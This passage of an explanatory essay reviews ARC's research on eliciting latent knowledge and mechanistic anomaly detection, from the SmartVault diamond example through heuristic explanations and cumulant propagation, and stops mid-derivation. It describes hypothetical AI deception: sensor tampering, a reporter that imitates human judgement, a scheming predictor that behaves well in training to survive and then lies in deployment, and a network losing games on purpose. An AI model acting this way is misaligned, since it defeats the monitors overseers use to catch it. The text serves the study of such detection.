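# Mechanistic Anomaly Detection, Heuristic Explanations and the Assumption of a Single World Model

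## Asking a model what it knows, and the single world model this seems to require

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of checking a machine-learning model. It flags an output when the computation that produced it differs from the computation that normally produces such outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, introduced the method in 2022 as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem it had set out a year earlier. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal facts that it uses in its predictions but that do not show in its outputs.

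The phrase "what a model knows" suggests that the model has an internal picture of the situation, a world model, from which one could read the answer to any question. Training does not label any part of a neural network as its world model, and a network may have several partial ones or none. Mechanistic anomaly detection is appealing partly because it appears to assume less, since it compares ways of computing an output and leaves open what the model believes. It is hard to judge whether it does assume less without first seeing what the original problem assumed.

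### A diamond, some cameras and a predictor

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever burglar, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a learned model, the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure goes through action sequences until it finds one whose predicted footage this second model rates highly.

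People can rate the footage even when they cannot follow the actions, which makes the system both useful and unsafe. Some action sequences they cannot follow keep the diamond in place, while others swap it for a fake or feed the camera a false image. If the footage comes out the same, the search does not favor the plans that keep the diamond in place. Making measurements look good without making the measured thing good is called sensor tampering. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them. But they object that sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any number of cameras, and that people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

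Their alternative starts from the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will show a diamond after a complicated plan has removed the real one, its computation must somehow have taken the trick into account. So they add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault with simple plans and blatant attempts at tampering, so human labellers can say with confidence what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that no labeller could follow.

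### Two reporters that fit the same data

At least two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's internal account of events into human terms. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is safe, both answer "yes" when it is. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers when someone has hacked the camera undetectably and taken the diamond: the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The training set cannot contain reliably labelled examples of undetectable hacking, so the two reporters get the same training loss. Labelling errors favour the simulator, because it reproduces a labeller's mistake while the translator is penalized for contradicting it.

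*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under varying qualities of oversight, still introduces ELK with the same two reporters. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the worry about these reporters as theorems. They consider agents whose answers are optimal under the training objective across a set of distributions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every such agent is an "evaluation simulator", their more general version of the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between these agents may still produce an evaluation simulator. In one of their examples, a model labels code as correct or faulty. Perfect labels on easy snippets fit both "is this code correct?"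 and "would the engineer call this code correct?", and the answers differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem about perfect feedback establishes a possibility, but not its likelihood. It also covers only strategies that judge agents by their behaviour, so training could still favour one reporter because of how it computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues had already tried several versions of this. Penalising complexity stops favouring the translator over the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed. The translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, but this specification grows with the predictor and eventually becomes longer than the simulator. Penalising computing time has a similar problem.

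A subtler idea was to reward reporters that use early stages of the predictor's computation, because what happens to the diamond comes before its image on the screen. This fails if a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. What people will believe is then determined before the theft, so a reporter rewarded for using early computation can base its answers on what people will believe rather than on what happens to the diamond. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas, it received 197 proposals and grouped about 90% of them into families according to the counterexamples that defeat them.

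### Where "translate" has a clear meaning

All of this presupposes that there is something for the direct translator to translate. To pin that down, Christiano and colleagues work through a test case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Every node comes with a probability distribution over its own values given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplied together, these give a probability for every complete state of affairs:

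$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)\big)$$

A node can stand for something as coarse as "the diamond is in the room" or as fine as the voltage on a wire. To make a prediction, the model fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, computes the joint distribution of all the other nodes given these, and outputs the part about later footage. This inference can take a great deal of computation, because it means finding which combinations of hidden values best explain the evidence. An idealized model would list every possible world with its probability, but any real system would have to approximate.

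An example with invented numbers shows how the two reporters differ. Suppose the net has three nodes besides the actions: whether anyone tampers with the camera, whether the diamond is present, and what the camera shows. Tampering here means removing the diamond and leaving a false image of it on the camera. The predictor models the planned actions as opening a back door and assigns tampering a probability of 95%. The camera shows a diamond either way, so the predicted footage looks perfect, but the predictor assigns only a 5% probability to the diamond being present. A person with the same three nodes, who cannot follow the actions, assigns tampering a probability of 1% and, after watching the footage, is 99% confident that the diamond is present. The direct translator therefore reports 5%, and the human simulator reports 99%.

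In that example the two nets have the same nodes, so translating just means copying values across. Translation is still well defined when the nodes differ, as long as each human node is a function of the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", and the predictor has a node for each point in space that records what is there. The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human node to match. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions, and infers the diamond's location from them as the human would.

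An appendix to the same report gives a case precise enough to program. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. The predictor keeps a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid. Humans in this world see only the total count of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, one of which has size five and drifts diagonally. Each such object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. To say how likely an object is at place $\ell$ and time $t$, the translator adds up the probability of every history $w$ that has the right pattern there:

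$$P(\text{object at } \ell, t)=\sum_{w\ \text{with the pattern at}\ (\ell,t)} P(w \mid \text{observations})$$

The example also illustrates the complexity problem. The description of a pattern grows in proportion to its number of cells, while the rules people use to predict the object grow more slowly. The honest reporter may therefore be the more complicated one for large enough objects.

Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that, outside such cases, they have no precise account of what the translating functions should do or why they should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because they correspond to reality, and that translation goes from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net.

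Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a partial answer. They consider two Bayesian agents who make the same predictions about a pair of observations but may use different hidden variables to do so. One agent can guarantee that its hidden variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, exactly when its variable meets two conditions. The observations must be independent of each other once the variable is known (mediation), and each observation alone must determine the variable (redundancy). Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be determined from any large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed states of distant chunks carry no further information about one another.

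In the vault example, the human is the agent who wants the guarantee, and the redundancy condition causes the problem. Suppose the observations are footage from two cameras. If the footage looks identical with and without the diamond, it does not determine whether the diamond is there. The theorem tolerates small errors, but this does not help much. If a perfect deception happens one night in a thousand, the footage leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the diamond on average, so redundancy nearly holds, but all of the remaining uncertainty concerns the deceptions. A translation could be almost perfect by this measure and still fail to reveal a theft. The theorem also assumes two agents who each have a generative model with hidden variables, so it cannot be used to establish whether a trained network is such an agent.

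### ARC's defence of the test case

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no trained network does inference in a tidy Bayes net. They expected a real predictor to be messy, and thought it might exploit simple correlations, reason deductively, learn while it runs, or use different kinds of model for different situations. They used the Bayes net anyway because of how they do research, which they describe as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails. The aim is a strategy that works however training shapes the predictor, so the breaker's world has to be possible but does not have to be likely.

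They also thought the case was informative about realistic models. A messy predictor would probably use something like Bayes-net inference for some of its work, so a solution would have to handle that too. They thought it would be strange for a reporter to succeed on realistic predictors but fail on this one, where an honest answer is easy to describe. They also doubted that messiness would make honesty easier to train. At most, it might delay the failure. A method that failed at a billion parameters in the clean case might work up to a trillion in a messy one, because most of the messy model's parameters would not belong to any monolithic model.

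This seems right as a defence of a test that proposals have to pass, since a strategy that fails on the Bayes net is not a general solution. But a strategy that passes may still fail on a patchwork, where it may be unclear what passing would even mean. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the AI has no such model, it isn't obvious what to map to the human's. Christiano and colleagues were aware of this too, and proposed that if someone solved the clear cases, they would next look for cases where it was unclear how the reporter should behave.

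For their recent theorems, Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable value of the variable in question according to the agent's subjective model. They represent that model as one causal diagram with the same variables as the true environment. They acknowledge that this sets aside mismatches between human and machine concepts, so the theorems do not resolve that problem. They also ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

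### Four claims about the predictor

To ask the predictor about the diamond, then, is to lean on some claim about its insides. At least four are available, from strong to weak:

1. The model has a single world model, one set of internal variables describing the situation, from which it reads all its predictions.
2. The model has a shared internal variable for the fact that matters, one internal quantity on which several predictions depend.
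3. On a given input, there is a fact about whether the model knows the thing in question.
4. The model's behaviour divides into separable mechanisms, distinct routes through its computation by which an output can arise.

A vault predictor with a single world model has one account of where the diamond, the robber and the cables are, and it derives its forecasts for every camera from that account. The Bayes net has a single world model by construction. A real predictor might instead have one routine for quiet nights, which extends the last frame, and another for break-ins, which tracks people and tools. Both might run during a very quiet break-in, and their predictions about the diamond could conflict. Christiano and colleagues expected a realistic AI to contain many inner models, in "a kind of complicated and fuzzy mess", and they say they assume less about the world model than earlier writers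 on the problem did.

A disorderly network can still contain a shared internal variable. In the simplest case, one neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and the forecasts for all the cameras depend on it. One could then look at that neuron and skip the reporter, after checking that it does not track whether a human would *think* the diamond is there. However, a predictor with a single world model may not have an obvious shared variable. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* contrasts a predictor that has objects such as the diamond built in with one that simulates physics in detail, where the diamond is just a stable configuration of atoms. The physics simulator has a single world model if anything does, but none of its basic variables represents the diamond. It has a shared variable only if a long and complicated function of atoms counts as one.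 The Alignment Research Center also describes a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of claims in an internal language. The claim that the diamond is gone might appear anywhere in the list, depending on what the predictor noticed first, so no fixed position holds that fact from one night to the next.

It may be enough to determine whether the predictor knows, given tonight's footage and actions, that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge (philosophers have standards for belief that bear on this), but they list conditions that together would make a strong case for it. They include that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the diamond, that this improves the model's predictions, and that on the input in question the same feature makes the model's output score better than it would if the diamond were still there.

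A feature that tracks the diamond reliably across inputs is already close to a shared internal variable, so the evidence that the model knows about the diamond on one night relies on the stronger claim that it has such a variable. The last item on the list is also hard to apply to a perfect deception. If the footage would look the same with or without the diamond, the forecast scores the same either way, unless the theft leaves a trace elsewhere in the data. Neither point refutes the list, which is offered as sufficient for a convincing counterexample, in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew, and expressly not as necessary for knowledge.

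The claim about mechanisms can be stated without saying what the model knows. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) version of the vault example, the diamond normally looks the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a replica between two frames, the image is still the same, but now because the robber studied the original and copied it. If the predictor computes these two cases differently, one might detect the difference without deciding what the predictor believes in either case. The 2021 report already contained a version of this idea, in a proposal to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. ARC later made the idea central when it moved from training reporters to testing whether an output arises for the normal reason.

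A predictor might lack even this. Suppose it has learned only that a still room will look the same in the next frame as it did in the last. It will predict a diamond on screen both after an uneventful night and after a robber has left a convincing photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, and it will compute both predictions in the same way.

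## From training a reporter to testing for the normal reason

Christiano and colleagues came to the question of why an output arises through their last attempts to rule out the human simulator. Penalties on complexity, computing time and the use of late stages of computation all had counterexamples, so they tried two more ideas.

One proposal was to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on details such as which variables stand for the diamond, so it would produce gibberish with a different predictor. A human simulator ignores those details, so it works with almost any predictor. However, a bad reporter could contain a description of its own predictor, imitate a human when the predictor matches that description, and give nonsensical answers when it doesn't. If the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of a few physical laws would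 be, the description adds little to the reporter's size.

Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing a reporter's answers across inputs. Suppose two nights have nearly the same actions and footage, but tampering is obvious on only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only on that night is probably a human simulator. But a bad reporter could work out which answers would look consistent to people and give those. They suspected that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth. They also thought this strategy might take less computation than honest translation when the predictor is large, though they called this argument far from watertight.

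### Reasons for consistency

An honest reporter (the direct translator) and a dishonest one (the human simulator) might both be consistent, but for different reasons. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator meets this expectation because something inside the predictor links the two facts, and the translator exposes that link. The human simulator meets it by searching for a consistent explanation of the footage.

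Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed to search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and to penalize the wrong kind of reason. They used "reason" to mean, roughly, a way of verifying that the model is probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check for consistency. A much shorter way would exist if one neuron represented "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another represented the same fact at eleven minutes, and a large weight connected them.

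They weren't sure how to use such reasons. One could prefer simple reasons, or reasons that depend on facts about the predictor and not about the reporter. They also described a version that treats consistency as evidence. It compares the probability of finding a given reason if the reporter correctly matched the human's model to the predictor's with the probability of finding it if the reporter were random. If the first were large enough relative to the second, the reporter would probably be honest. Consistent answers from a human simulator would be weak evidence of honesty, because its search for a consistent story already explains them. This version still relies on the original problem's assumption that the human and the predictor each have a model of the same reality.

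The 2021 report presented this as the most exciting of its approaches, although it also called the idea "pretty vague". Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. According to the report, it was no longer clear whether the problem had any fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones. But by November 2022 the Alignment Research Center was working almost entirely on reasons, and the strategy it described no longer involved training a reporter, though no impossibility result had forced it to give up on penalties.

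### The procedure

The procedure starts with a function $f$ that runs the model on an input $x$ and returns a number measuring some property of the output. In the vault example, $f(x)$ could be 1 if the predicted footage shows the diamond in place and 0 otherwise.

One then collects a trusted set $D$ of inputs on which people are confident that outputs look good because things are good. The model must also predict reasonably well on $D$, because otherwise there would be no regularity to explain.

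The next task is to explain why $f$ behaves as it does on $D$. The Alignment Research Center wants an explanation based on the model's weights and the input distribution, and it hopes to use heuristic explanations, which are non-rigorous arguments of this kind. Another true answer is that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality, and in reality diamonds stay where they are. The Center sets this answer aside because the weights determine the model's behaviour however they came about.

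Finally, given a new input $x^*$, one considers how far its value lies from the average on the trusted set:

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

The test measures how much of this difference comes from the normal reasons (the mechanisms that explain the variation on $D$) and how much comes from something new.

Suppose $D$ contains 1,000 nights. On 800 of them the diamond stayed put, and on 200 a robber took it in plain view of the camera, so the mean of $f$ is 0.8. Tonight the system proposes a plan that nobody can understand, and the predictor forecasts a perfect picture of the diamond, so $f$ is 1, which is 0.2 above the mean. If the forecast arises as it did on the 800 nights, because the diamond is still there and produces the image, the normal reasons account for all of the 0.2. If the forecast depends on a false image in front of the lens, they account for none of it, since without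 the false image the predictor would have forecast an empty pedestal.

The subtraction stops being useful if every trusted night ends well, because the mean is then 1 and the difference is zero on both honest and tampered nights. That leaves no difference to attribute to old or new reasons. In an appendix, the Alignment Research Center avoids this problem by asking what fraction of the good appearance itself the normal reasons explain.

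Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, which may indicate that a different process produced them. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether $f$ handles an input in the usual way, however strange the input is. A night with snow on the skylight may resemble nothing in $D$, while the predictor still forecasts a diamond because the diamond stays put. On another night the actions and the footage may all look familiar, but the predictor forecasts a diamond because a robber is about to leave a replica. An ordinary detector would tend to flag the snow and miss the replica. The Alignment Research Center adds that a model might even process a few harmless members of $D$ abnormally. The difference between an unfamiliar input and abnormal processing matters in the vault because people want the system for plans they could not have come up with, and a detector that flagged every unfamiliar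 plan would rule those out.

In the vault example, people can discard a flagged plan. If the flag shows that a deployed model has begun to misbehave, they can shut it down and retrain it on the offending case. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this may be inadequate when even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or when nobody can supervise the case even after it is flagged.

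### Trusted examples as the standard

The trusted set determines what counts as normal, and the whole procedure depends on this. People choose the set's members using what they know about the vault. For example, they may have guarded the room all night, or allowed only simple plans that they understood. They do not have to find the part of the network that represents the diamond, or establish that any part does. To this extent, the method assumes less about the model than asking it questions does.

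Reporter training also started from easy cases, but those cases were not enough to identify the honest reporter. Anomaly detection only needs to determine whether the hard case works like the easy ones. However, $D$ defines the normal reason only by example, so whatever mechanism produces good-looking outputs on the trusted nights counts as normal, even if people wouldn't describe it as "the diamond is safe".

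People can also be wrong about $D$. Suppose that on five of the 800 good nights a robber swapped the diamond for a fake and nobody noticed. A complete explanation of why the footage looks good on $D$ then has to include swapping, so the same trick will pass as normal on the next night. Labelling errors reward a reporter for imitating the labellers, whereas here they add a bad mechanism to the list of acceptable ones. The Alignment Research Center points out that the problem can arise even if no trusted night involved tampering, because tampering may still have had some probability under the distribution the nights came from, and the best explanation would then include it. The proposed remedy is to ignore a small share of the explanation, which works only if tampering is rarer than that share.

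Keeping $D$ clean is harder when the danger comes from the model itself. The Alignment Research Center imagines a video predictor whose real goal is to increase the number of paperclips. In training, it predicts accurately because it has worked out that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. People can judge every output in $D$ correctly and still have a trusted set produced entirely by a hostile model.

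The hope is that different mechanisms explain the variation in predictions during training and the rebellion. In training, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays the same, whereas in the rebellion they vary because the strategy calls for different lies. Subtracting the mean helps because a motive that is the same throughout $D$ explains none of the variation there. A detector would not have to identify the model's beliefs or decisions, as long as the two sources of variation affect the predictions through different parts of the computation.

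David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, questions this approach in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He argues that if the model's usual reason is described broadly, a scheming model turns on people for that same reason, because it has always done whatever was most useful at the time for gaining power. A narrow description would separate the betrayal from the earlier good behaviour, but it might also raise false alarms about harmless novelties. He doesn't claim that no description in between would work, only that he never understood why one must exist.

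He also suspects that such a model would already have made small, invisible subversive moves during training. If so, its decision to be honest varied within $D$, and the argument from a constant motive fails. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to assemble a training set that is diverse enough to be useful but contains no misaligned behaviour. I think this is the more serious of his two objections to trusted examples, because even a perfect account of mechanisms would not resolve it.

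### A slow trusted model as the standard

A second way to define what counts as normal requires no judgements about the world. According to Matolcsi, ARC often worked on a simpler setting called safe distillation. In this setting, a trusted model $T$ reasons at length before it answers, so it is slow. Developers train a second model, $U$, to do the same tasks much faster. They worry that $U$ may be a schemer that gives good answers in training and will betray them once it recognizes that it has been deployed. An anomaly is any case in which $U$ does something $T$ would not have done.

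This definition is exact, and it mentions neither diamonds nor beliefs. Running $T$ every time would satisfy it but make $U$ pointless, so the detector has to run about as fast as $U$. This could be possible in principle, because $U$ learned to solve the same problems, and the right parts of its computation might show what $T$ would answer. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC regards safe distillation as strictly easier than the general problem, and as something any full solution would have to handle.

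Matolcsi questions how one would use $T$, beyond defining the anomaly. As he remembers it, the vague plan was to find circuits in $U$ that play the same role as steps in $T$'s reasoning. This looks hopeless in his chess example, where $U$ is a very strong chess network and $T$ is the minimax algorithm, which works through every possible continuation of the game and takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move. To explain why, and to notice when $U$ deliberately plays a bad move, one would have to match the network's activations to parts of an enormous search that the network never carries out. He cannot imagine what that match would look like.

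He thinks more realistic pairs are not much better. If $U$ answers in a single pass through its network and $T$ writes out a long chain of thought, it is unclear which parts should correspond. If both can search the web or consult people, their agreement also depends on what is on the web and how people reply, which no analysis of the weights could reveal. He concludes that a trusted model makes the question clearer but not much easier to answer, and that one would still have to detect anomalies from examples.

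Matching circuits also resembles the direct translator, since both look for correspondences between the workings of two systems. Safe distillation defines an anomaly without referring to the model's beliefs, but detecting anomalies by matching circuits would bring back much of the translation problem.

Matching may not be the only way. In the discussion under Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reader asked what it would mean to explain a chess program. The reply was that an explanation should let one estimate how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. If the network plays badly on purpose in some games, the estimate for those games should fall, although the word "trying" would never appear in the result. The explanation doesn't have to correspond to minimax, because the rules of chess define a win. But the reply gives no method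 for finding such an explanation, and another reply in the discussion concedes that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

### From central project to back burner

In late 2022 anomaly detection was close to the centre of ARC's work. About a third of the research went into defining heuristic explanations and another third into using them to detect anomalies. The remaining problem was how to find the explanations. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, and introduced him as working on mechanistic anomaly detection.

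The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) still calls it the most promising approach to telling mechanisms apart. By then, though, heuristic explanations had a second main application, low probability estimation, which is estimating the chance of outputs too rare to turn up in a sample. In an experiment on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations had already beaten naive sampling at this task, though it did not beat a direct search for inputs that cause the rare output.

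Two years later the emphasis had shifted further. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to monitor a model's training, use the structure that emerges to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and train the model to lower that estimate. Anomaly detection is the last of the plan's five ingredients and the only one marked "optional". The author believes it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked. But he writes that nobody has stated this hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, that he could not begin to say how the method would work, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". He speaks only for himself, and reports that many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

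Counterexamples had ruled out the penalties on reporters, but no counterexample led to this. A counterexample can't refute a conjecture that hasn't been stated precisely. The lack of one is a weak defence by ARC's own standards, since the 2021 report counted a failed attempt to make an idea precise as a failure to learn from.

In the more recent *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announces his return as executive director. The plan is to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour elsewhere, and build better training objectives from those predictions. Anomaly detection is not central again. In a footnote, Christiano says he still believes that explanations will help to define objectives in terms of what causes the regularities people observe. ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations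 at all.

According to one reply in the discussion, ARC is currently working on computational phenomena with precise definitions, and will then move on to observable phenomena that are still straightforward to define. It will leave for later the task of identifying something like the presence of a diamond as the cause of certain regularities. The reply calls that task "philosophically tangled" and says the ideas for it are far from complete. Another reply suggests that much could be achieved without this, by estimating the chance that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. That estimate would miss a takeover so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing, just as the cameras would miss a perfect fake.

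## What a heuristic explanation is

To test whether a new output arose for a normal reason, a detector starts from an explanation of why $f$, the function that runs the model and scores its output, behaves as it does on the trusted set. It then has to work out how much of the new output the same explanation covers. A program has to do this on inputs that people don't understand, so the explanation has to do more than satisfy a human reader.

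### Weaker than proof, stricter than a story

A proof would be exact enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers and then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Their longest proof checks every input and gives the tightest bound. At the other extreme, a trivial proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between exploit structure in the network, and the more structure they use, the tighter the bound for a given length.

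The Center supported this work, but it doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks. A proof has to account for every way parts of the network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to use its worst-case value, which loosens the bound. Proving that something lacks structure is also notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect any other share.

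People who study the insides of networks already reason more loosely than a proof allows. For example, a researcher might explain why a neuron in an image network detects curves by citing the strong weights it receives from an earlier curve detector. Another neuron might cancel that signal. A proof would have to rule this out, but the researcher assumes there is no such neuron until someone points to one. ARC wants to keep this kind of assumption and make the rest of the argument formal. A draft by Gabriel Wu does so for the network that picks the largest number. It approximates the error terms that the proofs bound, and its estimates come much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds do, which is encouraging, though the network is tiny.

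In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) place heuristic arguments between formal verification and interpretability. A machine could check such an argument, as it can check a proof, but the conclusion would remain open to revision. They doubt that we can rely on explanations in words, because it isn't clear that every model works in a way people could understand, or what "understanding" would mean.

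Running a model many times can also show how it usually behaves, but not why. If a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, that is excellent evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, and better evidence than a heuristic argument that might have overlooked something. Sampling would give the same estimate even if someone scrambled the circuit cryptographically so that nobody could tell how it works. Christiano and colleagues call sampling inductive reasoning, because it infers from the outputs that some cause must exist. They want deductive estimates, which start from the circuit's definition and work forward to its outputs. In the vault, sampling could establish that the predictor forecasts a diamond on 80% of trusted nights, but it would not reveal a mechanism to compare a new night against.

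### The presumption of independence

Their starting point is a default guess about products. If nobody has pointed out a relation between two quantities $X$ and $Y$, one treats them as unrelated:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

When someone does point out a relation, one corrects the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this the presumption of independence, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it earlier in essentially the same form.

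Number theorists use the principle to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$, which gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs. But they are not independent. A prime $x$ above 2 is odd, so $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, and with all the known corrections it is about 30% above $N/\ln^2 N$. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs, but the argument gives a good reason to expect it.

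The same argument applied to $x$ and $x+1$ also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1. That estimate falls to zero once someone notices that one of the two numbers must be even. The probability a heuristic argument gives therefore accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the argument has missed a relation.

The diamond vault gives a simpler case. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera, and each sensor reads "fine" on 90% of nights. Let $C$ be 1 when the camera reads "fine" and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be the same for the plate. The presumption of independence predicts that both read "fine" with probability

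$$0.9\times 0.9=0.81.$$

Over 1,000 nights, that means both sensors read "fine" on 810, they disagree on 180, and both raise an alarm on 10.

Now suppose someone examines the predictor and finds that a single internal variable $S$ drives both forecasts. It is 1 on 90% of nights, and each sensor reads "fine" exactly when it is 1. The sensors then never disagree, and both read "fine" on 900 nights. The missing piece is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together:

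$$\text{Cov}(C,P)=\mathbb{E}[CP]-\mathbb{E}[C]\,\mathbb{E}[P]$$

Here it equals the variance of $S$, which is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Adding it to the first estimate gives $0.81+0.09=0.9$, the true figure.

The 0.09 correction explains the sensors' agreement only if we derive it from the way $S$ feeds into both outputs. Subtracting 0.81 from the observed fraction of nights on which both sensors read "fine" would also give a correction, but it would explain nothing. Even a derived correction doesn't establish what $S$ stands for, because a robber who falsifies both readings would also make them vary together. Using covariance to locate a common cause therefore takes further steps.

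### Carrying the corrections through a network

The vault example has one product and one relation, but a network has many of each, so we need a rule for passing estimates from one step of the computation to the next. Christiano and colleagues develop such rules for arithmetic circuits, which compute an output from random inputs by adding and multiplying.

Suppose a circuit computes $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The crudest method of estimating the output's mean tracks only means. The two factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. This ignores that $z_2$ appears in both factors. Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of values varies together. The two factors have a covariance of 1, and adding this to the product of their means gives the right answer, 1.

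In general, if $\mu_i$ is the mean of a value $x_i$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ its covariance with $x_j$, then the product $x_k=x_ix_j$ has mean

$$\mu_k=\mu_i\mu_j+\sigma_{ij}.$$

This step is exact. However, later steps also need the covariance of $x_k$ with every other value $x_\ell$, and that depends on how three quantities interact. Christiano and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the three follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which adds the least information beyond the known means and covariances. The estimate is then

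$$\sigma_{k\ell}=\sigma_{i\ell}\,\mu_j+\mu_i\,\sigma_{j\ell}.$$

One can treat a neural network in the same way, layer by layer. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. If the activations have means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the weight matrix is $W$, then the weighted sums have means $W\mu$ (plus any constants the layer adds) and covariances $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. To carry these through the nonlinear function, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. Christiano and colleagues tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow networks and often found it much more reasonable than tracking means alone, though they give no figures.

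Covariances still miss relations that appear only among three or more quantities. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coins that come up $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Z=XY$. Any two of the three are unrelated, so covariance propagation estimates that $XYZ$ averages 0. In fact $XYZ=X^2Y^2$, which is always 1. The third cumulant $\kappa$ captures this. It is what remains of the average of a triple product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for. This equals the average product of the three deviations from the means $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$:

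$$\kappa(X,Y,Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big]$$

For the coins it equals 1. Larger groups have cumulants too, and means and covariances are the first two kinds. Cumulant propagation carries them all forward and presumes that any unspecified cumulant is zero, which extends the presumption of independence to groups of any size.

There are too many cumulants to track them all, though. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. An argument in this system is therefore a list of the cumulants worth tracking, with all the others set to zero. This gives "pointing out a relation" an exact meaning. It also lets us take an explanation apart by removing items from the list, which anomaly detection will require.

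The method has a serious flaw. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list records a covariance of 0.9 between $X$ and $Y$ and another of 0.9 between $Y$ and $Z$. It leaves out the pair $X$ and $Z$, so the method sets their covariance to zero. Its estimate for the average of a certain square is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-2Y+Z)^2\big]=6-3.6-3.6+0=-1.2,$$

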